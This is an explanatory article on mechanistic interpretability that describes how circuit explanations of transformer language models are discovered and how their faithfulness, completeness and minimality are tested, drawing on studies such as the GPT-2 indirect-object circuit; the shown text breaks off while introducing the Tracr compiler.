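# How to judge whether a circuit explanation of a neural network can be trusted

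## What a circuit explanation is and how it is found

A circuit explanation is a claim that a small part of a neural network produces a particular behaviour of the whole. Such claims come from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to recover the computation a trained network performs from its internals, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. Researchers have to recover the computation because nobody writes a network's rules down. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs are good, but doesn't label what any number is for. If a few dozen components account for most of the network's performance on a task, a researcher can study those and ignore the rest. This is only safe if those components accurately reflect how the whole network performs the task, and checking this has become a research subject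 of its own.

### The network as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. Between input and output, each token position carries a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel. The model's components read from the stream and add their results back into it, while the stream itself does no processing. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's, and a head "attends to" the tokens it reads from. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks transform the information at a single position.

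Since components only ever add to the stream, whatever a component reads is a sum. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of layer i as

y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + … + y_(i−1)),

where y_0 is the input text in numerical form and the other terms are the outputs of earlier layers. Each term in the sum is a connection from an earlier component to a later one, even if many layers lie between them. So the transformer is a graph. Its nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, and its edges are these separate contributions. A circuit is a subgraph, a selection of nodes and edges that leads from the input to the logits.

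GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it, but the number depends on how finely the researcher divides the model into nodes. A node can be a whole layer, a head, a head at one token position, a single neuron, or a unit of a replacement model (a second network that imitates parts of the first). Two papers can therefore each report "the circuit" for the same task but describe subgraphs of different graphs.

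### The indirect object circuit

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small does indirect object identification (IOI). They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 attention heads in seven groups.

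| Group | Role in the example sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Previous Token Heads | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Induction Heads | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first one; signal that the name is a repeat and where it stood |
| Duplicate Token Heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and write down its position |
| S-Inhibition Heads | At the last token, pick up that signal and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
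| Name Mover Heads | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | Push against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence in "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | Mostly idle; copy the name if the regular Name Movers are knocked out |

Wang and colleagues claimed that the 26 heads, which account for 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, do most of the task. They also stated limits to this claim. They never intervened on the MLP blocks, ran out of time for some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, and could only guess why a model would have heads that work against the right answer (perhaps to hedge against confident mistakes). Their tests supported the explanation but also exposed gaps in it.

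### Patching and ablation

To learn whether a head matters, researchers change its output and see what happens to the model's answer. The basic technique is activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out as three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and save every component's output.
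2. Run a corrupted prompt, in which the second "John" becomes "Sally". No name now repeats, so "Mary" and "John" come out about equally likely.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the value saved in the clean run.

If the preference for "Mary" comes back, that component carried information that changing the name had destroyed. One can also patch in the other direction, putting a corrupted value into the clean run to see whether the model still gives the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions are not equivalent. Restoring a clean value tests whether a component is sufficient, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one changes nothing, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it is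 irrelevant. If the job needs both heads, restoring only one changes nothing and may lead to the same mistake.

The choice of corrupted prompt also determines what the experiment can detect. Changing the second "John" to "Sally" picks out components that respond to whether any name repeats. Changing it to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, so it picks out components that track which name is the indirect object. Neither change would reveal a component that only signals that the next word should be a name, since that is true of all three prompts.

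Ablation means replacing a component's signal with something that lacks the relevant information. Take one Name Mover Head at the last token of the example. There are three common replacements:

- **Zero ablation** sets the head's output to zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the head's usual output level and zero is an arbitrary departure from it.
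- **Mean ablation** substitutes the head's average output over many sentences. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammatical template but three unrelated names. The average still carries the fact that a name belongs here, but no longer which name.
- **Resample ablation** substitutes the output that the same head gave on one other prompt, such as the "Sally" version. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer this, on the argument that zeros and averages can push a network into states that no real input would produce.

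Testing a whole circuit means ablating everything outside it at once. When the circuit is defined by edges, a node may send its true output to one neighbour and a replacement to another. Hanna and colleagues handle this by giving each edge a switch i, equal to 1 inside the circuit and 0 outside. The input to a node is then the sum, over its incoming edges, of i·z + (1 − i)·z′, where z is the sender's output in the current run and z′ is its output on the corrupted prompt. Setting every switch to 1 gives the full model on the clean prompt, and setting every switch to 0 gives the full model on the corrupted one.

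### Measuring how much of the behaviour survives

The usual measure for IOI is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over Wang and colleagues' sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". By design, a component that raises both logits equally leaves the measure unchanged, which is helpful for studying how the model chooses between the two names.

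The main alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two complete sets of next-token probabilities. If P(x) is the probability that the full model gives to token x, and Q(x) the probability that the circuit gives it, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)),

summed over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero only if the two agree everywhere, and it penalises a circuit that is too confident in "Mary" as well as one that is not confident enough. The price, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, is that it also registers many differences that have nothing to do with the task.

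A raw logit difference is hard to compare across tasks, so researchers rescale it. The form that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopted for their benchmark of interpretability methods is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m is the chosen measure, C the circuit, M the full model, and ∅ the empty circuit, with everything ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 3.3 for the circuit. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8/3.5 = 0.8. Dividing 3.3 by 4.0 would give 0.825, which is slightly too high because it includes the 0.5 that remains when everything is ablated.

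Although it looks like a percentage, this faithfulness score can rise above 1 or fall below 0. If an IOI circuit leaves out the Negative Name Mover Heads, which push against the correct answer, the logit difference might rise to 4.7 and the score to 1.2. The score falls below 0 when a circuit does worse than the empty one. Both happen in practice. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, in which one entry's IOI circuits for GPT-2 small averaged 2.43 across circuit sizes. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports a score of −0.17 for an arithmetic circuit from the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 when it was tested on a task about which object is in which box.

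A score of 2.43 is good if the aim was to find the components that help the model answer correctly. But it is far too high for an explanation of what the model does, since the model itself scores 1 by definition. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two metrics, one that rewards high scores and one that measures distance from 1.

### How researchers find circuits

Wang and colleagues worked by hand, starting at the logits and tracing backward to find which earlier heads fed the ones they had already identified. Simple patching would not have been enough. When Zhang and Nanda later patched the heads one at a time, using the logit difference as their metric, they detected only one of the three Name Movers. This manual search is slow, and since 2023 most of the effort has gone into automating it.

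ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, starts with the full graph and works from output to input. At each edge, it substitutes the corrupted value and measures how much the KL divergence rises. If the rise is below a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a date range with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But ACDC has to run the model for every edge, its results depend on the settings, and it tends to miss components that hurt performance, such as the Negative Name Movers.

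Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge using only two forward passes and one backward pass. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) multiply the change in an edge's signal between the two prompts by the gradient of the measure, which is the rate at which the measure changes when that signal changes slightly. The k edges with the highest scores form the circuit. The estimates are rough, and on a small model they correlated only weakly with true patching effects (R² of 0.27). EAP still matched human-found circuits better overall than ACDC did.

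EAP can miss an important edge if its gradient is near zero at the clean prompt. To avoid this, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs (five in their experiments). *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that every prompt still needs a corrupted counterpart that lines up with it.

Learned edge masks find a circuit by optimisation. Bhaskar and colleagues give each edge a switch that can take any value between 0 (off) and 1 (on). They train the switches to keep the output close to the full model's while turning off as many edges as possible, then round each switch to 0 or 1. Because the switches train together, the method can take account of edges that only matter in combination, which scoring edges one by one cannot. On a logic task, their circuit matched the performance of a 13-billion-parameter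 model with 0.04% of its edges. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) applies the same idea to nodes, and reports much smaller circuits than gradient scores gave at the same performance.

EAP-IG did best on average when Mueller and colleagues compared methods in 2025. It sometimes beat exact patching of every edge, even though it only approximates that method. They suggest that exact patching did worse because it used fewer examples, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when thousands of edges are removed together. Several of the stronger entries in the competition later that year combined methods, for instance by using EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge masks.

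### What a circuit paper may be claiming

All of these methods return a list of edges. A paper about a circuit usually claims more than that. It may claim one or more of the following: that these components matter for the behaviour, that they carry out a particular algorithm, and that the explanation holds beyond the inputs tested. These claims are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

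Ablation tests whether the components matter, but it doesn't show what they do, so a circuit could score a perfect 1 without anyone knowing what its heads compute.

To test the algorithm, one has to test the roles it assigns to the components. Wang and colleagues tested some of these roles. They used the weights of the Name Mover Heads to check whether these heads copy whatever name they attend to. The name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A more general test is to intervene on a step of the supposed algorithm. If a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying the one, then replacing its internal "carry" with the one from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, should make it answer 32 instead of 42. Mueller and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1, using a method that searches the model's activations for a carry signal.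 At the best layer, the intervention produced the predicted answer in 65% of cases. On the same model, EAP-IG's arithmetic circuits were almost indistinguishable from the full model on the faithfulness measure. So the components had been identified but the algorithm remained in doubt, though 65% might also mean that the search failed to isolate a carry signal that is really there.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results don't show how a model behaves on prompts other than those used, so testing whether a circuit explanation generalises requires new inputs. Wang and colleagues built their IOI prompts from 15 templates. When they tried sentences in which Mary is also mentioned twice, the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to her second mention, a pattern their analysis does not cover. Rai and colleagues later tested whether circuits generalise on IOI and three other tasks, rewording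 the prompts or making them harder without changing the task itself. They compared 136 pairs of variants, and each variant's circuit remained faithful on the other variant in only 43 pairs.

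## Ablation tests: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit can have a high faithfulness score and still leave out components that the full model uses, or include components that do nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore judged their IOI circuit by faithfulness, completeness and minimality. In most later evaluations, researchers either use these criteria or dispute them.

### Three criteria and the scores for IOI

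Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the heads in circuit C run normally and mean ablation replaces all the other heads. Let M be the full model, and let C∖K be the circuit with a further set of heads K ablated. The criteria are:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there is some set K of its other heads for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

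In the faithfulness test, the IOI circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's value. All the MLP blocks kept running during this test. When Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP block except the first, the logit difference dropped to −1.1, so "John" now had the higher logit. The 87% is therefore the result for 26 heads plus all the MLPs, and is not evidence that the heads could do the task alone.

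The completeness test is meant to detect redundant components that a circuit leaves out. Suppose a model contains two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, and either can do the whole task. A researcher who finds only C₁ will measure perfect faithfulness. But if the researcher then ablates C₁ from both the circuit and the full model (so K = C₁), the circuit has no components left, while the model can still do the task using C₂. This difference shows that C₁ was incomplete.

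One knockout is enough in that example because the two chains share no components, but in a real model they overlap. Suppose an IOI circuit omits the Backup Name Mover Heads. Ablating the whole circuit also removes the S-Inhibition Heads, and without those the backups probably couldn't distinguish "Mary" from "John". The model and the circuit would both fail, so the test would show no gap between them. The gap appears only if the researcher ablates the three Name Movers and leaves the rest intact. When Wang and colleagues did this in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

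The set K that exposes an omission depends on what is missing, which nobody knows in advance, so the criterion covers every subset. But 26 heads have 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, and testing each one requires running both the circuit and the model on a batch of sentences.

Wang and colleagues sampled subsets instead. Ten random subsets gave small gaps, and so did knocking out one group of heads at a time. They then built K greedily, at each step drawing a handful of heads at random and adding the one that widened the gap most. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original logit difference. One set it produced contains two Name Movers, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head. Because sets like this mix heads from different groups, the researchers couldn't say what their circuit was missing.

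Redundancy also explains why the minimality criterion counts a head as necessary if it matters under some knockout of the other heads. If a circuit contains both C₁ and C₂, removing one head from C₁ changes nothing because C₂ takes over, but the same removal breaks the circuit if C₂ has already been ablated. For example, once three of the four S-Inhibition Heads are ablated, ablating the remaining one lowers the logit difference from 0.43 to 0.24.

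All 26 heads passed, because ablating each one could change the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's. The test is easy to pass, since the criterion sets no minimum for a "large" change and the researcher chooses K, the set of heads ablated beforehand. Two of the Backup Name Movers barely passed, with a change from 0.45 to 0.41, and only when the other name-moving heads and the negative heads were already ablated.

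Comparing the full 26-head circuit with a cruder one shows how well the criteria distinguish between explanations. The naive circuit has 13 heads and leaves out all the Backup and Negative Name Movers, and some of the Induction and Duplicate Token Heads. Wang and colleagues give its faithfulness gap as 0.1, which they call comparable to the full circuit's, so faithfulness does not separate the two. Random subsets and group knockouts did show that the naive circuit was less complete, but under the greedy search both circuits had similarly large gaps. The full circuit's advantage in completeness therefore depends on using the less thorough searches.

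### Circuits that pass for the wrong reasons

The formulas can also fail to measure the properties they are meant to measure. In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván, participants in the winter 2023–24 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, built toy models that show this. Their clearest example adds together the outputs of three components. Component A does the task perfectly. The other two ignore the input and always output −1 and +1 respectively, so they cancel. Ablating a component here means setting its output to zero, and F is 1 for perfect performance and 0 for failure.

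| Components left running | F |
| --- | --- |
| A, −1, +1 (the full model) | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| A, +1 | 0 |
| A, −1 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | 0 |
| Only one constant, or nothing | 0 |

Start with the circuit {A, +1}, and test it for completeness:

1. Let K be empty. The gap is |F({A, +1}) − F(M)| = |0 − 1| = 1, so the circuit is incomplete.
2. Delete +1 from the circuit, which leaves {A}. With K empty, the gap is now |1 − 1| = 0.
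3. The only other subset of {A} is A itself. Ablating A leaves an empty circuit, which scores 0, and a model consisting of −1 and +1, which also scores 0. The gap is again 0.
4. {A} has no gap for any K, so it is complete.

Removing a component made the incomplete circuit complete. Adding the missing −1 would also have worked, and the completeness score does not indicate which repair is better. Niels and Iván point out that the formula only removes components, so it does not directly test whether adding one would help.

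In the same toy model, a circuit can meet all three criteria even though two of its three components are unnecessary. The circuit {A, −1, +1} is the full model, so it is faithful and complete because no knockout can make the two differ. It is also minimal, since removing any one component takes F from 1 to 0. But {A} alone is also faithful and complete, and it is minimal because removing A takes F from 1 to 0. The minimality test doesn't detect the unnecessary constants because it removes one component at a time, and each constant is needed only to cancel the other. Later work distinguishes several grades of minimality, some of which involve removing components in groups.

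Whether a circuit passes the minimality test also depends on how the researcher divides the model into nodes. If the researcher treats −1 and +1 as a single node, removing that node has no effect, and the full model is no longer minimal. Splitting a node in two can therefore make a failing circuit pass. This is a problem for circuit research, where a node may be a layer, a head or a neuron.

Mean or resample ablation would avoid the mismatch in this example, because each would replace a constant with the same constant, and {A, +1} would then score 1. But if the two components varied with the input and still canceled exactly, ablating just one of them would leave a mismatch under all three methods. Trained networks can also contain opposed components. In GPT-2 small, Name Movers and Negative Name Movers push in opposite directions on the same task. We can't learn from the toy models how often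 trained networks contain canceling pairs like this.

In a second toy model from Niels and Iván, component B₁ normally suppresses B₂, which does the same job once B₁ is gone. A circuit without B₂ describes normal operation correctly but fails on completeness. Niels and Iván think one can argue for or against requiring such backups. The choice depends more on the purpose of the explanation than on logic. B₂ is a distraction for someone who only wants to know how the model produces its usual answer, but leaving it out would be a serious mistake for someone who plans to disable the behaviour by removing B₁.

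### The same circuits under different ablations

All three criteria are calculated from F, and F depends on how the researcher ablates. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identify six choices that researchers make in every such experiment.

| Choice | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Granularity | Heads and MLP blocks, separate inputs to each head, neurons, or learned features |
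| Component | Nodes, edges, or complete paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, the value from another prompt, or random noise |
| Token positions | Every position, or only particular ones |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run |
| Set | Intervene on the circuit, or on everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. The choices in the last two rows affect what the test measures, although the result is called faithfulness either way. If a researcher restores the circuit's clean values in a corrupted run, components outside the circuit can receive those values and pass them on. If the researcher instead corrupts everything outside the circuit in a clean run, the clean signal can only travel through the circuit.

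Miller and colleagues then retested three published circuits. For IOI, the original 87% came from ablating nodes, with mean values, at specific token positions. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and applying the ablation at every token position lowered them as well. Depending on the combination, the results ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so an edge-level test at those positions represents their hypothesis best. Its median score was well over 100%. (Edge-level tests don't always give the higher number: for other circuits, source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing connection of the named components, inflates the score.)

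The method of averaging also changed the score. The 87% is the circuit's mean logit difference divided by the full model's. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the first method gives 100%. The second method averages the separate ratios, 75% and 200%, and gives 137.5%.

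Scores also varied widely between prompts. On some, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the logit difference, presumably because the full model's difference was close to zero. Even within the middle half of the prompts, scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Scores were consistently higher when the sentence named the two people in one order rather than the other. A circuit can therefore match the model on average by overshooting on some sentences and undershooting on others, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

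The second circuit, Docstring, comes from a four-layer model that completes the documentation of a Python function with the name of the next argument. Its discoverers had tested it by resampling nodes. Miller and colleagues found that edge-level tests gave much better results with mean ablation than with resample ablation, so the discoverers' trust in their circuit might have depended on which method they picked. Scores were low when the test kept the named heads only at the token positions that the circuit specifies, which suggests that important computation happens at other positions.

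The third circuit, Sports Players, comes from the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, which has to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Under resample ablation, the circuit was right 0% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The replacement values came from an athlete in a different sport, so they steered the model towards a wrong answer. Mean ablation doesn't do this, and the circuit did much better under it. The circuit was proposed only as an account of where the model recalls the fact, which the 0% result doesn't refute.

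Miller and colleagues investigated whether there is a single correct type of ablation. They used Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into the weights of a small transformer. One such program outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". In the compiled model, one edge carries each token's position to an attention head. Zero ablation erases this information, so the edge must be included in the circuit. But the information is the same for every input of the same length, so resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy and the edge can be left out.

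Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three discovery algorithms on this model. The algorithms used resample ablation but were scored against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and none recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the three to work on edges and scored all three against the circuit that resample ablation requires, each recovered it perfectly.

They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For IOI, neither the zero-ablation circuit nor the mean-ablation circuit is a worse version of the other. Zero ablation is suitable if the circuit should include whatever makes the model predict a name, and mean ablation if the question is how the model predicts the right name, given that a name comes next.

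This explains only some of the spread in the scores. Although zero and mean ablation test different things, the order of averaging and dividing has no bearing on what is being tested, and neither does the number of sentences behind each mean. Yet IOI scores rose steadily as Miller and colleagues added sentences. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. Some choices also have a right answer. A circuit specified as edges should be tested by ablating edges, and on that test the best-known circuit in the field scores higher than the full model it is supposed to explain.

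### Testing circuits against chance

A score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what a bad circuit would get. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such scores with statistical tests, each built around a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data give strong reason to reject it. In their three strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal:

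- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to get the higher score. Formally, |P(Δ > 0) − ½| < ε, where Δ is the circuit's score minus the full model's and ε is 0.1.
- Independence: after knocking out the circuit, the score of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's score. If the two still rise and fall together, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit.
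- Minimality: removing a given edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would, more than 90% of the time. To get irrelevant edges, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit and removed one of its new edges. A circuit fails if the test rejects the hypothesis for even one edge, after a correction for testing many.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from Tracr models, so they were correct by construction. The Induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for instance by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The Greater-Than circuit performs the date-range task in GPT-2 small.

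| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The Docstring entry is unclear because the paper reports conflicting results. The main results list the circuit as minimal, but according to an appendix, only Induction and the Tracr circuits passed the minimality test, and fewer than half of Docstring's edges could be distinguished from irrelevant ones.

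No circuit from a trained model passed all three tests. The IOI circuit outscored the full model on 24% of prompts, and the other three circuits did so on 3% to 10%, whereas equivalence would require about half. These results are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem, because the test counts how often a circuit scores below the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scored slightly lower on every prompt would fail completely, while a much poorer account of the model would pass if it scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest.

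Passes also need careful interpretation, because a circuit passes these tests when the data don't show a defect, and it can pass simply because there is too little data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect. The Induction circuit performed best among the trained circuits, but it also had an easier setting. It comes from a two-layer model, and both its discovery and its evaluation used zero ablation, whereas the IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring tests used values from altered prompts.

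Two more flexible tests reverse the burden of proof. Here the null hypothesis is that the circuit is nothing special, and the circuit passes if the data reject it:

- Sufficiency: the circuit is more faithful than a random circuit at most 90% of the time.
- Partial necessity: knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out a random circuit at most 90% of the time.

The trained circuits did much better on these tests. IOI and Greater-Than were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model's edges, and Induction and Docstring were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. In the knockout test, removing any of the four circuits damaged the model more than removing equally large random circuits drawn from the edges outside it. Docstring no longer passed when the random circuits were drawn from the whole model.

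For IOI and Greater-Than, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out only the circuit. This happened with resample ablation but not with zero ablation, so Shi and colleagues warn against judging a circuit by knockout damage alone.

Finally, they deleted edges from the published circuits, starting with those that had mattered least individually. They could remove about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% of those of the IOI circuit without losing faithfulness. So published circuits can contain redundant parts, including the IOI circuit, whose heads had all passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test. The two IOI results are compatible because Wang and colleagues tested whole heads under knockouts chosen to bring out their effect, while this test removed single edges with the rest of the circuit intact.

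### When the reference value decides the result

These problems persist in newer models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) proposed a circuit for a task in which the model reads up to a dozen labelled sentences and must label another. The labels are arbitrary, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, so the model can only learn their meaning from the prompt. Gao and Gao studied three models of three to four billion parameters, mainly Qwen3-4B. In their account, some heads store at each label the kind of sentence it followed. "Reader" heads later look up the labels that match the new sentence, and "brake" heads make the label that appeared last less likely.

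They measured performance as a margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 0 means the two labels are equally probable, and a margin of 1 means the correct label is about 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one. To test sufficiency, they kept the named heads and replaced the output of every other head, but only at the last token, where the model gives its answer. The test therefore covers how the model reads its stored labels, but not how it stores them.

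The replacement for the other heads' outputs determined the result. The table gives the margins for Qwen3-4B with two kinds of label, symbols such as "foo" and rare words such as "zorp". The values for the matched prompts follow from the differences Gao and Gao report.

| Replacement for the other heads | Heads kept | Symbols | Rare words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the intact model) | All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
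| Average over ordinary text | 67 named heads | −0.88 | −0.79 |
| Average over ordinary text | Random set of the same size | −0.79 | −0.83 |
| Average over ordinary text | None | −0.81 | −0.82 |
| Value from a matched prompt | 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Value from a matched prompt | Random set of about the same size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| Value from a matched prompt | None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

With averages over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random heads, or than no heads at all. Taken alone, this would suggest that the circuit is worthless. Gao and Gao argue that the test itself had broken down. The replacements lay 2.5 times further from the heads' normal outputs than averages over the task's own prompts did. Substituting a thousand of them at once put the later layers in a state they had never encountered. With values from matched prompts, the named heads clearly beat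 the random ones. (The set had grown from 67 to 79 by then, because a search had turned up 12 more heads.)

Gao and Gao summarise the second result as about 60% of the margin for both kinds of label. Dividing each resampled margin by the intact one gives 49% for symbols and 59% for rare words, so the circuit seems to explain rare words better. Subtracting the margin with no heads kept before dividing, as in the faithfulness score that Mueller and colleagues use, gives 59% for symbols and 51% for rare words, so the circuit seems to explain symbols better.

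"Matched" also needs a precise definition. The dataset stored each prompt several times in a row with different pairs of labels, and the first version of the test took replacement values from the next prompt in the list. For the symbol labels, that prompt often had the same sentences with another invented pair, so the supposedly uninformative values carried the right mapping from sentences to labels. The 79 heads scored 0.49 above the intact model in that version, but 0.28 below it after Gao and Gao corrected the mistake. In another dataset, the next prompt had the labels swapped, so the same mistake introduced the wrong mapping. The error could therefore make a circuit look better or worse.

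Gao and Gao later added 110 heads that matter when the labels are meaningful words, for a total of 189 of the model's 1,152. This larger circuit scored higher than the intact model by 0.89 on symbols and 1.26 on rare words. They explain that most of what remains outside the circuit has an inhibiting effect, and they call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. It contains enough to produce the right answer, but it reproduces the model less closely than the 79-head version, which was off by only 0.28 on symbols and 0.47 on rare words. Wang and colleagues' definition of completeness, which this result does not meet, requires the circuit and the model to stay close when the circuit's own heads are knocked out.

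The Qwen3-4B circuit fails minimality if each head must be necessary in the intact model. Ablating the most important single head lowers the margin by only 0.14, and ablating the most important reader lowers it by 0.09. Yet ablating 20 readers together lowered it by 0.74, while ablating 20 random heads changed it by 0.02. Gao and Gao attribute this to a limit on each head's output. No head directly contributes more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. They didn't run Wang and colleagues' weaker test, in which a head need only be necessary after others are removed. Ablating one component at a time made this vital group look dispensable, and it made useless parts look essential in the toy model of Niels and Iván.

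### How far ablation can be defended

Papers in 2026 still use a fixed faithfulness threshold, typically 80% to 85%, to decide whether to accept a circuit. The IOI circuit passes this threshold under its original test, but so does the naive circuit with half the heads. A one-sided threshold also lets through circuits that far outperform the model, such as the 189-head circuit. When researchers add edges until a circuit reaches 85%, their finding is the number of edges it took, because they chose the 85% in advance. They still need to test the circuit on prompts that they didn't use in the search.

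Defenders of ablation argue that it is causal, takes little compute, and allows comparison across studies if researchers fully specify what they did. The causal claim holds up best. A head can attend to exactly the right word and still have no influence on the answer, and only an intervention can reveal this. The contrast between 20 readers and 20 random heads is good evidence that the readers matter, and inspecting attention patterns could not replace it. But an ablation shows how an altered network behaves. In GPT-2 small, backup heads compensated when the Name Movers were ablated, so the 5% drop greatly understates what the Name Movers contribute in normal operation.

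Only the weaker tests take little compute. The software from Shi and colleagues can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on a single GPU, but a full completeness test of the IOI circuit would take tens of millions of evaluations. The most specific kind of ablation, which treats every path from input to output separately, is often infeasible because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left it out of their experiments. Most published scores therefore come from the weaker tests, which a flawed circuit can pass most easily.

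The Tracr experiment gives some evidence that matching the ablation makes results comparable, since three algorithms that had seemed to fail all succeeded once the reference circuit used the same ablation as they did. But a full specification has to include more than the six choices in the table. Both versions of Gao and Gao's test used resample ablation on the same heads at the same position, so a methods section could have described them in identical words, but they took the replacement values from different prompts. Readers can only check this if researchers publish the prompt pairs or the code. Comparable scores can also be misleading, because in cases where researchers know which of two circuits is better, the worse one has sometimes scored higher on faithfulness.

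One safeguard that takes little compute is to run random circuits of the same size, and the empty circuit, through exactly the same ablation. This exposed the problem in the experiment with ordinary text. The margin of −0.88 would have looked like evidence about the named heads in particular if random heads had not scored −0.79.

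## Controlled tests where the right or the better circuit is known

Nobody knows the right circuit for a trained language model, so an ablation test can't compare a proposed circuit with it. Even the IOI circuit, which researchers often use to grade discovery methods, is a hypothesis with known gaps. Some researchers therefore choose a circuit first, build a network that implements it, and check whether discovery methods can find it.

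### Building a network around a known circuit

The Tracr compiler (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), which Miller and colleagues used to compare types of ablation, builds such networks without training. It translates a program written in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that changes each token's value separately becomes an MLP block, and one that gathers values from other positions becomes an attention head. The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, orders the components so that each runs after those it depends on, and writes out the weights.

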